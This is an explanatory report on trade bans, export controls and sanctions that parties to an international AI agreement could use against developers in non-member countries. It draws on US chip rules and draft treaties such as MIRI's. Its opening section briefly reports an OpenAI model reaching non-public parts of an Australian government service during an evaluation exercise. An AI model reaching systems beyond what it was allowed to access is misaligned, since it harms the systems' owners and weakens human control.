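# Trade bans and secondary sanctions against AI developers outside an international agreement

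## What does it mean to shut an AI developer out of the market?

Trade bans and sanctions let a government put pressure on people and firms outside its own territory. They come up in AI policy because an international agreement binds only the countries that join it. Suppose a group of countries agrees to cap the size of AI training runs, or to inspect the companies that carry them out. The rules don't bind a developer in a country that stayed out. A developer inside the group that finds the rules too strict can leave, if it can set up a company abroad, rent computers there and persuade enough of its engineers to move. Here, a *member* is a country that has joined the agreement, a *non-member* is one that has not, and an *outside developer* is an AI developer working from a non-member country, whether it started there or moved there.

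The agreement's members have reason to care about outside developers because a model can cause trouble far from the company that trained it. In June 2026, a model belonging to the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health-insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

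The members have no authority to order an outside developer to stop, but they can refuse to sell to it or buy from it, and press others to do the same. How much this hurts the developer depends on what it needs and who else can provide it.

### What a developer buys and sells

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. A developer can buy these chips or rent time on chips in someone else's data centre over the internet, which is known as remote access. Either way, the chips need a building with enough electricity and cooling. The developer also needs engineers with rare skills and enough money to pay for training before it has any customers.

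Other firms' models are also an input. A developer can use an ordinary customer account to train its own model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. It can also steal a model outright. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. When an input of this kind leaves a member country, customs may have no shipment to inspect.

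Most developers sell a hosted service, in which the model runs on servers the developer controls and customers reach it through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets one company's software use another's). Some developers also publish open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which anyone can then download and run. Open weights bring in little money directly, but they help the developer build a reputation, recruit staff and attract customers who later pay for the hosted version. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

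Lab A is a hypothetical company in a non-member country, where it rents 20,000 data-centre chips of the same class as Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. It earns $1bn a year, of which $600m comes from businesses in member countries, $100m from consumers in those countries, and $300m from the rest of the world. It publishes the weights of some of its models and keeps the others private. These figures are illustrative and not based on any real company's accounts.

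So Lab A earns 70% of its income in member countries but has no chips there. The split between businesses and consumers also matters, because a ban is easier to enforce against businesses. A bank or a hospital signs contracts, keeps invoices and answers to a regulator, while a person with a phone can hide their location with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another country.

### Four measures

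*Supply denial* means refusing an outside developer chips, rented computing power, models, money or staff from member countries. The United States already does a version of this to China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

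Such denial is usually partial. Chinese buyers can still get Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, if they have a licence. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he wanted only "older chips" to go to China and would be content with none going at all, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Each denial also means a lost sale for someone in the denying country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, as has Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent takes a harder view. In a coalition, every member country with something to sell would have a similar argument.

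*Market-access denial* means barring an outside developer's models and services from sale or use in member countries. For example, a member government could order app stores to drop Lab A's chatbot and forbid companies on its territory to connect their software to Lab A's models. If every member did this and everyone complied, Lab A would lose $700m a year. It would still have all 20,000 chips, and they would keep running as long as someone paid the rent, which could be the remaining customers, a patient investor or the host government.

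*Primary sanctions* forbid a country's own people and firms from dealing with a named target. They can cover far more than chips. A member that put Lab A under full primary sanctions would make it an offence for a local bank to hold the lab's account, for a local fund to buy Lab A's shares, or for one of the member's citizens to stay on the payroll. The member needs no help from abroad to do this, because its courts already have jurisdiction over everyone the order covers. The order does not bind foreigners, so a data-centre company in a non-member country can keep renting chips to Lab A, and a bank in another country can keep handling the payments.

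*Secondary sanctions* penalise foreign third parties for dealing with the target, usually by cutting off their access to the sanctioning country's banks, technology or market. The standard example is the US campaign against Iranian oil. Axios reported in May 2026 that the US Treasury had sanctioned several Chinese "teapot" (small independent) refineries for buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Beijing responded by ordering companies not to comply, so a Chinese firm that did business with one of those refineries had opposite instructions from two governments. The equivalent for Lab A would be telling the company that owns its data centre to evict the lab or lose its dollar account and its deliveries of new chips.

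These categories overlap. Supply denial and market-access denial describe what the outside developer loses, whereas primary and secondary sanctions describe whom the members command or threaten. Members can deny Lab A chips by commanding their own chip companies, by threatening a foreign landlord, or both. The US limits of November 2026 are close to the boundary between primary and secondary sanctions, since they concern American technology in buildings in other countries. That boundary still matters because governments tend to react very differently to the two kinds of sanction. A state may annoy its neighbours by telling its own banks whom to serve, but if it tells their banks whom to serve, it can expect something like Beijing's order to the refineries' partners.

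### Three kinds of non-member

Whether these measures work depends heavily on where Lab A has settled. The same measure could put the company out of business in one country and barely slow it down in another.

Suppose Lab A operates from a small island with no chip industry, cheap electricity and a willing government. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers and cooling roughly double that, so 20,000 of them need about 30 megawatts, which many small grids can supply. But every chip has to come from abroad, and so, probably, do the spare parts, the technicians and the bank's connections to the dollar system. The agreement's members would only have to deter a handful of firms, and the host could do little to retaliate. The main difficulty is timing, because chips that arrived before the ban would keep working after it. The lab might also find another willing host nearby.

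On 20 November, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. KJZZ described this as an announcement of penalties, without any detail of how they would work. If a rule follows, developers outside the agreement would have fewer American-built data centres abroad to rent from. That would be a form of supply denial, whatever the motive.

The situation is different in a mid-sized state with large data centres, such as a Gulf monarchy that has already spent heavily on imported chips and makes a national business of renting them out. Lab A would be one tenant among many. Some of the others would probably be companies from member countries, so the members could not cut off the whole state without hurting their own firms. They could instead ask it to evict Lab A in exchange for continued chip deliveries, and the state could make demands of its own.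 Much would depend on bargaining, and it is hard to say in advance which side would need the deal more.

Denying chips to a great power that makes its own, such as China, delays AI work there but does not stop it. "China makes chips too," Trump said on 20 November, adding that if the United States would not sell to them, they would make their own. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the H200 while they tried to build their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. Both men may be right, but neither is a neutral witness. The shortage of orders is also weak evidence of the quality of Chinese chips, since buyers might hold back because the local product is good enough or because their government presses them to. If Lab A were based in China, it might also find enough customers or state money at home to replace part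 of the lost $700m, and its suppliers would have a government willing to tell them to ignore foreign sanctions.

The United States would be even harder to shut out if it stayed outside the agreement. It is home to Nvidia and OpenAI, and its sanctions frighten foreign companies largely because so many of them need dollars. A coalition without the United States would be trying to use tools that the United States controls. The country could plausibly stay out, since Trump has declared it opposed to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported in late November.

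### Where the talks stand

As of 4 December 2026, there is no binding international agreement to restrict the development of advanced AI, though researchers have drafted treaties, some with clauses on countries that don't join. The closest governments have come is talks between the United States and China.

The US and China held one round of official talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years, according to Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should resume talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington on 23 to 25 September, the two sides set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November,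 and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

China calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, while the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It would be hard to describe a club of countries that punishes outsiders for building AI as anything other than such a scheme.

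Bessent sounded more ambitious in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes pointed out on 17 November that China's public summary did not list those items. By then, the governments had announced no date for the November exchange, and nobody had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Joint enforcement against third countries would require much closer cooperation than that.

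Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved in the decision. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contains this, and neither government has explained how the understanding would operate or who would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump announced that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" on AI, a change of tone from September, when he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. A fourth meeting of the year may follow in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

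None of this commits Washington to restrict the development of AI. Some in Congress want it to, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. The administration's restrictions instead target China's supply of chips, and the Commerce Department issued the latest of them two days before the Shenzhen summit opened. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the countries, and he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

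The US measures against China are an imperfect guide to what a coalition could do. They exist to preserve an advantage, and the published outcomes of the talks include no offer to lift them if China accepts limits on its own AI. Members of an agreement could offer to resume trade with any non-member that joins. A country with that option may therefore be more willing to accept limits on its AI than China's conduct under the chip limits suggests. But the US example may also make a coalition look more effective than it would be, because the Commerce Department can tighten a rule without first persuading other governments to do the same.

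## What have drafts of AI agreements proposed for countries that stay out?

An agreement to limit AI does little for its members if developers elsewhere can continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, contains a full draft treaty, with measures against non-members that range from a ban on chip sales to military strikes. Three earlier proposals, from 2023 and 2024, rely mainly on trade measures.

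All four drafts come from researchers and deal directly with a coalition of countries. But no government has tried them, so they are poor evidence of what ministers would sign.

### Certifying countries

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested that an international body might set safety standards for advanced AI and certify countries that meet them. Governments could then restrict AI imports from countries without a certificate. Each government would decide for itself how to treat an uncertified country, which could regain access by meeting the standards. The paper compared this to aviation, where a government can close its airspace to flights from a country that lacks certification from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

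The suggestion takes up one sentence of a long paper, in a passage on how to persuade countries to take part. A gentler idea in the same passage is to offer AI technology or computing power only to participants. Ho and colleagues also noted that many countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, without being full members, because they see an advantage in it. They had doubts about small clubs of like-minded countries, which can decide more easily but may find it harder to enlist others later.

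Trager (2023), who also worked on the aviation proposal, extended the idea with eleven co-authors. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual firms or projects. Participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and would restrict exports of AI inputs to those jurisdictions. These restrictions are optional in the basic version. In a stronger version, a country must write them into its own law before it can be certified, so that it can't gain the benefits of joining while still trading freely with outsiders. The scheme covers only civilian AI, so its standards would not apply to a non-member's military projects.

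Certifying countries means members don't have to inspect every foreign developer, but it treats all the developers in a country alike. If Lab A's host country has no certificate, Lab A could lose its $700m of sales in member countries however carefully it works. Lab A can then lobby its host to adopt the standards or move to a country that has already adopted them. A careless lab in a certified country keeps its customers unless the country loses its certificate because of the lab's failings.

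The rule on goods is harder to apply. A phone with Lab A's model installed embodies Lab A's AI under any interpretation of the rule. It is less clear whether a chair does if the factory used Lab A's chatbot to answer email, and a customs officer couldn't tell from the chair that the factory had used it.

### A club of chip suppliers

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies use their hold on the chip trade to enforce AI safety rules. O'Keefe put their share of the chip supply chain's value at more than 90%. Countries that joined would regulate advanced AI at home and share its benefits, especially with poorer members. They would also coordinate to keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from non-members, and could deny them large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of models known to be very risky.

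Instead of an import ban, O'Keefe proposed that members require any advanced system developed or deployed on their territory to meet common safety standards. Lab A could keep its customers in member countries if its models passed, and the scheme would not cover models without dangerous capabilities. A careful developer would fare better under O'Keefe's scheme than under one that certified countries. O'Keefe's scheme would also put less pressure on the host government, because a developer that can qualify by itself has less reason to lobby for national rules.

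Members would negotiate the standards, write them into their own laws, and check compliance through inspections and reviews of one another. O'Keefe modeled the export controls on COCOM, the committee through which Western countries coordinated theirs against the Soviet bloc. He wanted formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. A member that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut off its access to advanced AI hardware and software.

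Most countries could join by accepting the whole package. O'Keefe left open whether only democracies should qualify. If so, China could not join and would gain nothing by changing its conduct, so for China the plan might amount to the existing US chip limits backed by more governments.

The shared benefits might include subsidised access to models, computing capacity to run them, or cash. O'Keefe worried that a country could collect the benefits and then leave, taking chips and model weights with it. Members could more easily withdraw access to a model hosted outside that country, but a government may not want its hospitals to depend on a service that another country can switch off.

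The plan dates from July 2024 and depends on American leadership, which is hard to expect while Trump opposes global regulation of AI.

### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, think AI companies are on course to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) before anyone knows how to control it, and that it would plausibly cause human extinction. Their draft defines ASI as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is much narrower than what the Trump administration means by "super intelligence". The draft would halt advanced AI development, possibly for decades, whereas O'Keefe would let it continue under safety rules.

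An Executive Council governs the agreement. It starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

Article IV limits training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Members must prevent runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and smaller runs need no permission. Further training of a model that predates the agreement has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

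These ceilings are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Lab A's 20,000 chips would get there in about 14 hours if they ran as efficiently. One reason for setting the limit so low is that developers keep finding more efficient methods, which have cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year.

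### What the draft would deny to non-members

Lab A's host country has not signed, so Article IV doesn't bind it. The agreement would affect it mainly through Article VI, on chips. Sales of AI chips between members would be presumed approved, but sales to non-members of AI chips, or of the machines that make them, would be presumed refused. Members would also need authorisation to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. The restrictions would therefore affect the whole country, including car factories and hospitals that have nothing to do with Lab A.

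Chipmaking machines face stricter rules than chips, even among members. Each transfer of the machines needs the agreement of both the United States and China, because a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave. AI chips are less of a concern because they go out of date within a few years.

As a reward for joining, a country may keep and use AI chips, as long as any group more powerful than 16 H100s is in a declared facility open to inspection. In a separate post on countries that stay out, MIRI also proposes giving members access to the coalition's own computing clusters for socially beneficial uses. Poorer countries, which might otherwise find the monitoring too expensive, would get technical help and cost-sharing.

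A non-member could get part of this reward without joining. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that Article VI does not stop an outside developer from renting chips in a member country over the internet. They rely on inspectors in the data centre to catch any forbidden training. They suggest that members could also ban non-members from renting chips or using members' AI models through an API, but the draft leaves this optional. The inspectors may well be enough to prevent a training run above the ceiling, but Lab A could still rent supervised chips to serve its customers and train small models, so its host would have less reason to sign.

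In the post, MIRI proposes import bans on AI services from non-members because their developers could skimp on safety and undercut firms that pay for compliance. The treaty has no separate article on denying market access, but it includes trade restrictions among the steps that members should normally try before using force against a project aimed at ASI. The post's ban could shut out a harmless translation app because of where its developer is based, whereas the treaty's restrictions respond to evidence of a dangerous project.

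### The duty not to assist

Under Article VIII, members would be forbidden to assist prohibited research. The technical body would choose what to prohibit from a list that includes better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Assistance includes funding, hosting, teaching, publishing and supplying controlled tools. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Any of the three countries that belonged to the agreement would have to stop the part of the work within its jurisdiction.

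In its post, MIRI goes further and says the duty should follow people and firms across borders, and that researchers should know they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member to escape the rules. Article VIII itself requires governments to prevent prohibited research within their jurisdiction. Whether a member could prosecute a citizen for work done on Lab A's island would depend on its own criminal law.

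If Lab A had only recently moved abroad, this duty could hurt it more than the chip ban. Its chips would already be in place, but many of its engineers would still have families, savings and citizenship in member countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers in total, and that perhaps hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced work. Members could plausibly keep track of many of these people, and the draft provides for interviews and for monitoring where they work. MIRI also proposes funding places in safer research for former AI developers, which would make them more expensive for an outside developer to hire.

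### From sanctions to force

Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is working towards ASI in breach of the draft's limits, or is about to, whether or not the project is in a member country. These actions include cyberattacks to sabotage the work, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft doesn't specify which members should impose the sanctions, how severe they should be or how long to wait before using force.

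A single member can decide to strike. It must publish a statement naming its target and its conditions for stopping, though it may delay publication for security reasons. The Executive Council reviews the action but decides by consensus, so as long as it consists of the United States and China, it apparently could not rule against either country without that country's consent.

The attacks must stop when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips involved, or when the attacking country decides that the threat has passed. The presumption against chip sales would remain until the host country joined. None of the fifteen articles covers how a country joins or who can turn it away, a surprising gap in a treaty meant for worldwide membership.

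The rules for leaving are much more detailed. A member must give 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking machines. This would work well if the country cooperated, but Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Third parties

None of the four proposals explicitly provides for secondary sanctions. The "economic sanctions" in the MIRI draft could include them, but Scher and colleagues don't discuss whether members should punish, say, a foreign bank that handles Lab A's payments. O'Keefe mentions enforcing laws beyond a country's borders only as a way for influential members to deal with other members' lapses.

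The import rule from Trager comes closest to a secondary sanction. Suppose a phone maker in a third country installs Lab A's model on its phones. It could no longer sell those phones in member countries, even if its own government had a certificate and it had never sold anything to Lab A. But the rule applies to the product rather than the company, so the phone maker could go on selling its other phones and would keep its bank accounts.

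The MIRI draft has less need for secondary sanctions over chips because it restricts chip supplies to every non-member. Lab A's landlord is also in a non-member country, so members would normally refuse to sell it new chips whether or not it evicted the lab. Members therefore could not get the lab evicted by threatening to withhold new chips. They would have to offer the landlord an exception to the ban or make a different threat. The draft also gives members no specific way to deter a non-member that makes its own chips from selling them to Lab A.

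### Do members have any standing to act against non-members?

If a lab in a country outside the agreement trains a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, neither the lab nor its host country has broken a promise, and the host can reasonably ask what right the members have to punish them.

Article XII of the draft declares that ASI developed anywhere would threaten every member, and it invokes the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. It also argues that the threat could develop so fast that members may have to act first. Scher and colleagues add that no agreement can prevent a country from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security. They prefer to write the right to act into the treaty, where they can attach conditions, such as a ban on annexing territory.

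The objection is weak against a refusal to trade. A member needs no authority over Lab A to refuse to sell it chips or buy its services, provided the member's other treaties allow this. The objection is stronger against sabotage, seizure and the arrest of researchers abroad, because members would then be enforcing their rules on people who never accepted them.

For those measures, the reply depends on how dangerous the outside project is, which the draft partly settles in advance. Under Article II, members must assume that any unauthorised development above the training limits aims to create ASI. This would apply to a non-member that trained a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, even if it only wanted a better chatbot. Scher and colleagues defend strict limits by arguing that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and that even a 10% chance of extinction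 is unacceptable. Someone who shares that estimate may accept the assumption as a reasonable precaution. Someone who puts the risk far lower would see a strike on Lab A as an ordinary attack on another country. The import ban would add to their suspicion, since MIRI justifies it partly as protection for the members' own firms.

The draft also gives the accused country no way to contest the evidence. Article XI lets only members complain about the misuse of Protective Actions. Members also agree not to retaliate against one another over these actions, but the country hosting Lab A has made no such promise.

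A country that signed and later withdrew would have weaker grounds to object to Protective Actions than one that never signed, because Article XV states in advance that a country remains subject to them after withdrawing.

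## Can outside developers be cut off from chips and rented computing power?

Refusing to sell is the measure members could defend most easily, and chips are what Lab A would find hardest to get elsewhere. Twenty thousand chips fill a building, draw as much power as a small town and come from a supply chain with very few companies, whereas an engineer can take a flight and a stolen model fits on a hard drive.

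### A short list of suppliers

Nvidia owns no chip factories. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's AI chips and packages each one with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. Three companies dominate the supply of that memory. TSMC buys its machines from a handful of toolmakers, including ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Even Chinese chip designers depend on Western design software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.

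The US House of Representatives' select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party has described what happened when governments closed one of these points early and left others open. In 2019, the first Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, out of China. China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. The two governments left most Chinese factories free to buy ASML's previous generation of machines, and China's share of those sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Chinese factories have reportedly upgraded some of their older machines with second-hand parts, well enough to make 7-nanometre chips for phones and AI.

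The committee tells this history to argue for tighter controls. Still, the 2019 ban is the closest precedent for a coalition's chip ban, because two governments had to agree and they denied the machines to a whole country. If it is a fair guide, a chip ban would depend much more on whether the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea joined the agreement than on whether fifty other countries did.

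### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

Ordinary export controls apply to goods that leave a country, but the US foreign direct product rule also covers foreign-made products if the maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose essential equipment derives from such technology or software. Practically every advanced chip factory contains American machines, so a Taiwanese company making chips for a Chinese customer may need a licence from Washington even if the chips never enter the United States. A manufacturer that ships without a licence risks fines and the loss of American machines, spare parts and repairs.

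The AI chip version of the rule applies worldwide, and the Commerce Department kept that scope when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip covered by the rule stays covered when built into a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review (2026). In December 2024, the department added two more such rules and put controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

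If the United States joined, a coalition could use the reach of US export controls, though the other members would have to accept Washington deciding what their companies may sell. If the United States stayed out, the coalition would need the home governments of TSMC, ASML and the memory makers to impose their own export bans, and Washington might well object.

### Huawei since 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, has been subject to the rule for longer than any other large company. In 2020 the United States extended it to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs, and TSMC, which had made Huawei's best processors, stopped supplying them.

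In 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, which Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cited as a sign that American controls on 5G technology had failed. Huawei's recovery in AI chips was partly due to deception. In October 2024, researchers found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B processor. According to the House committee, a Chinese design firm called Sophgo had ordered nearly three million of these parts as if they were for its own product and diverted them to Huawei. TSMC has faced a possible $1bn penalty.

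By 2025 Huawei's leading AI chip was the Ascend 910C, which the committee describes as roughly comparable to the H100 of 2022. American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Even those depended on foreign suppliers, because China's main memory maker had not reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory.

After five years of the ban, Huawei's chip was about three years behind Nvidia's, and its production was far below American output. The ban therefore seems to have kept a rival country behind, although the estimate comes from officials of the government that imposed the ban. It looks much less effective at stopping a single developer, because two hundred thousand chips of the H100's class would equip ten companies the size of Lab A.

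Huawei also had advantages that few outside developers would share, including a huge home market and a government determined to keep it in business. A company on the small island would have neither, and no local factory to turn to.

### Renting instead of buying

Chinese developers that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a $1.2bn deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 Blackwell B200s. A B200 does more than twice the work of an H100, so Tencent's deal covered more computing power than Lab A has. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was using a provider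 called Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia.

Tan wrote in May 2026 that these arrangements were legal, even for data centres inside the United States. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, had long advised that a company selling computing time ships nothing to its customer and so needs no export licence.

Confusion over the rules on chip purchases widened the gap in US export controls. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, anywhere in the world. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of this requirement into its AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme, so sellers could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.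 BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did, but allowed legitimate data centres to keep running the chips they already had until further notice.

*Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that the department in effect admitted American firms might have sold chips to Chinese subsidiaries for over a year. Nobody has published a count of the chips involved.

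BIS now says that many of the rentals were illegal too. The 2023 rule covered chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese parent, and BIS says this always included a Chinese customer that remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicted that this reading would surprise many companies in the region. Members of an AI agreement could avoid this dispute by defining from the start whether "supply" means owning a chip, housing it or using it.

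### The rule of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment on it. It mainly works by requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres outside the United States that rent too much computing power to the wrong customers. A server maker would need one, for example, to fill an order for these chips from such a data centre in Japan.

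The server maker must find out where the data centre's customers and their ultimate parent companies are headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore counts as Chinese. The restricted places are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule would not apply to Lab A unless its small island were on the embargo list. A coalition could use the same test with a list of its non-members instead. Lab A could then escape the restriction by moving its parent company into a member country, but the members' own rules would apply to it there.

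The server maker needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equal to about 760 H100s, or roughly 300 B200s. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) called the threshold notably low, because the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

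The count includes linked data centres, which are separate sites that share work and data as a single system, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by serving a Chinese customer from three connected buildings. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), BIS also counts computing power used by middlemen, meaning unrestricted customers that train models for a restricted company, take part in training them or provide models to it.

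All this depends on knowing the customers. The server maker in the example has never met them, so it must ask for the data centre's own checks on who owns and controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the server maker knew about a forbidden use, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) noted that suppliers may have to look at who controls a customer as well as who owns it.

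If the Japanese data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese developer after the chips are delivered, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and the operator needs a licence even if someone else imported them. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops and social networks, are exempt if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate text or images don't qualify for this exemption.

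Operators that served restricted companies before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS said in guidance on 1 December that it would review requests one by one, according to VOA.

BIS also named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries from which chips were especially likely to reach forbidden buyers. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any of them, whoever the data centre's customers are, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS will consider how good each country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. Holland & Knight also list a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, so the rule covers at least one Gulf monarchy of the kind that might host Lab A.

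Under the last part, BIS will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export-control system. It may also put the people and firms involved on the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that can't receive controlled American technology without a licence.

A coalition might find this model attractive because it puts most of the work on companies that want something from the members. But its effect depends on how BIS handles the applications. The bureau expects only about a hundred more a year and has published no criteria for judging those from data centres, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Lawyers at WilmerHale doubt that BIS had the authority to issue all of the rule. The Treasury and the National Security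 Council wrote it and directed BIS to release it. ChinaTalk questioned whether the Commerce Department would enforce it, particularly after Trump pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had briefly stepped down as chief executive. If two departments of one government can disagree this much, twenty member governments issuing licences separately would probably make inconsistent decisions.

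### How much training fits under the threshold?

The time a training run takes is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. An H100's peak is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 35% of the peak, 750 H100s (roughly the threshold) do 750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

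| Size of training run | 750 H100s | Lab A's 20,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ceiling in the MIRI draft) | 6 weeks | 40 hours |
| 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-R1, by MIRI's estimate) | 6 months | 1 week |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12 years | 5½ months |

The MIRI draft assumes that the chips run at full speed, so its figures imply that Lab A would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours.

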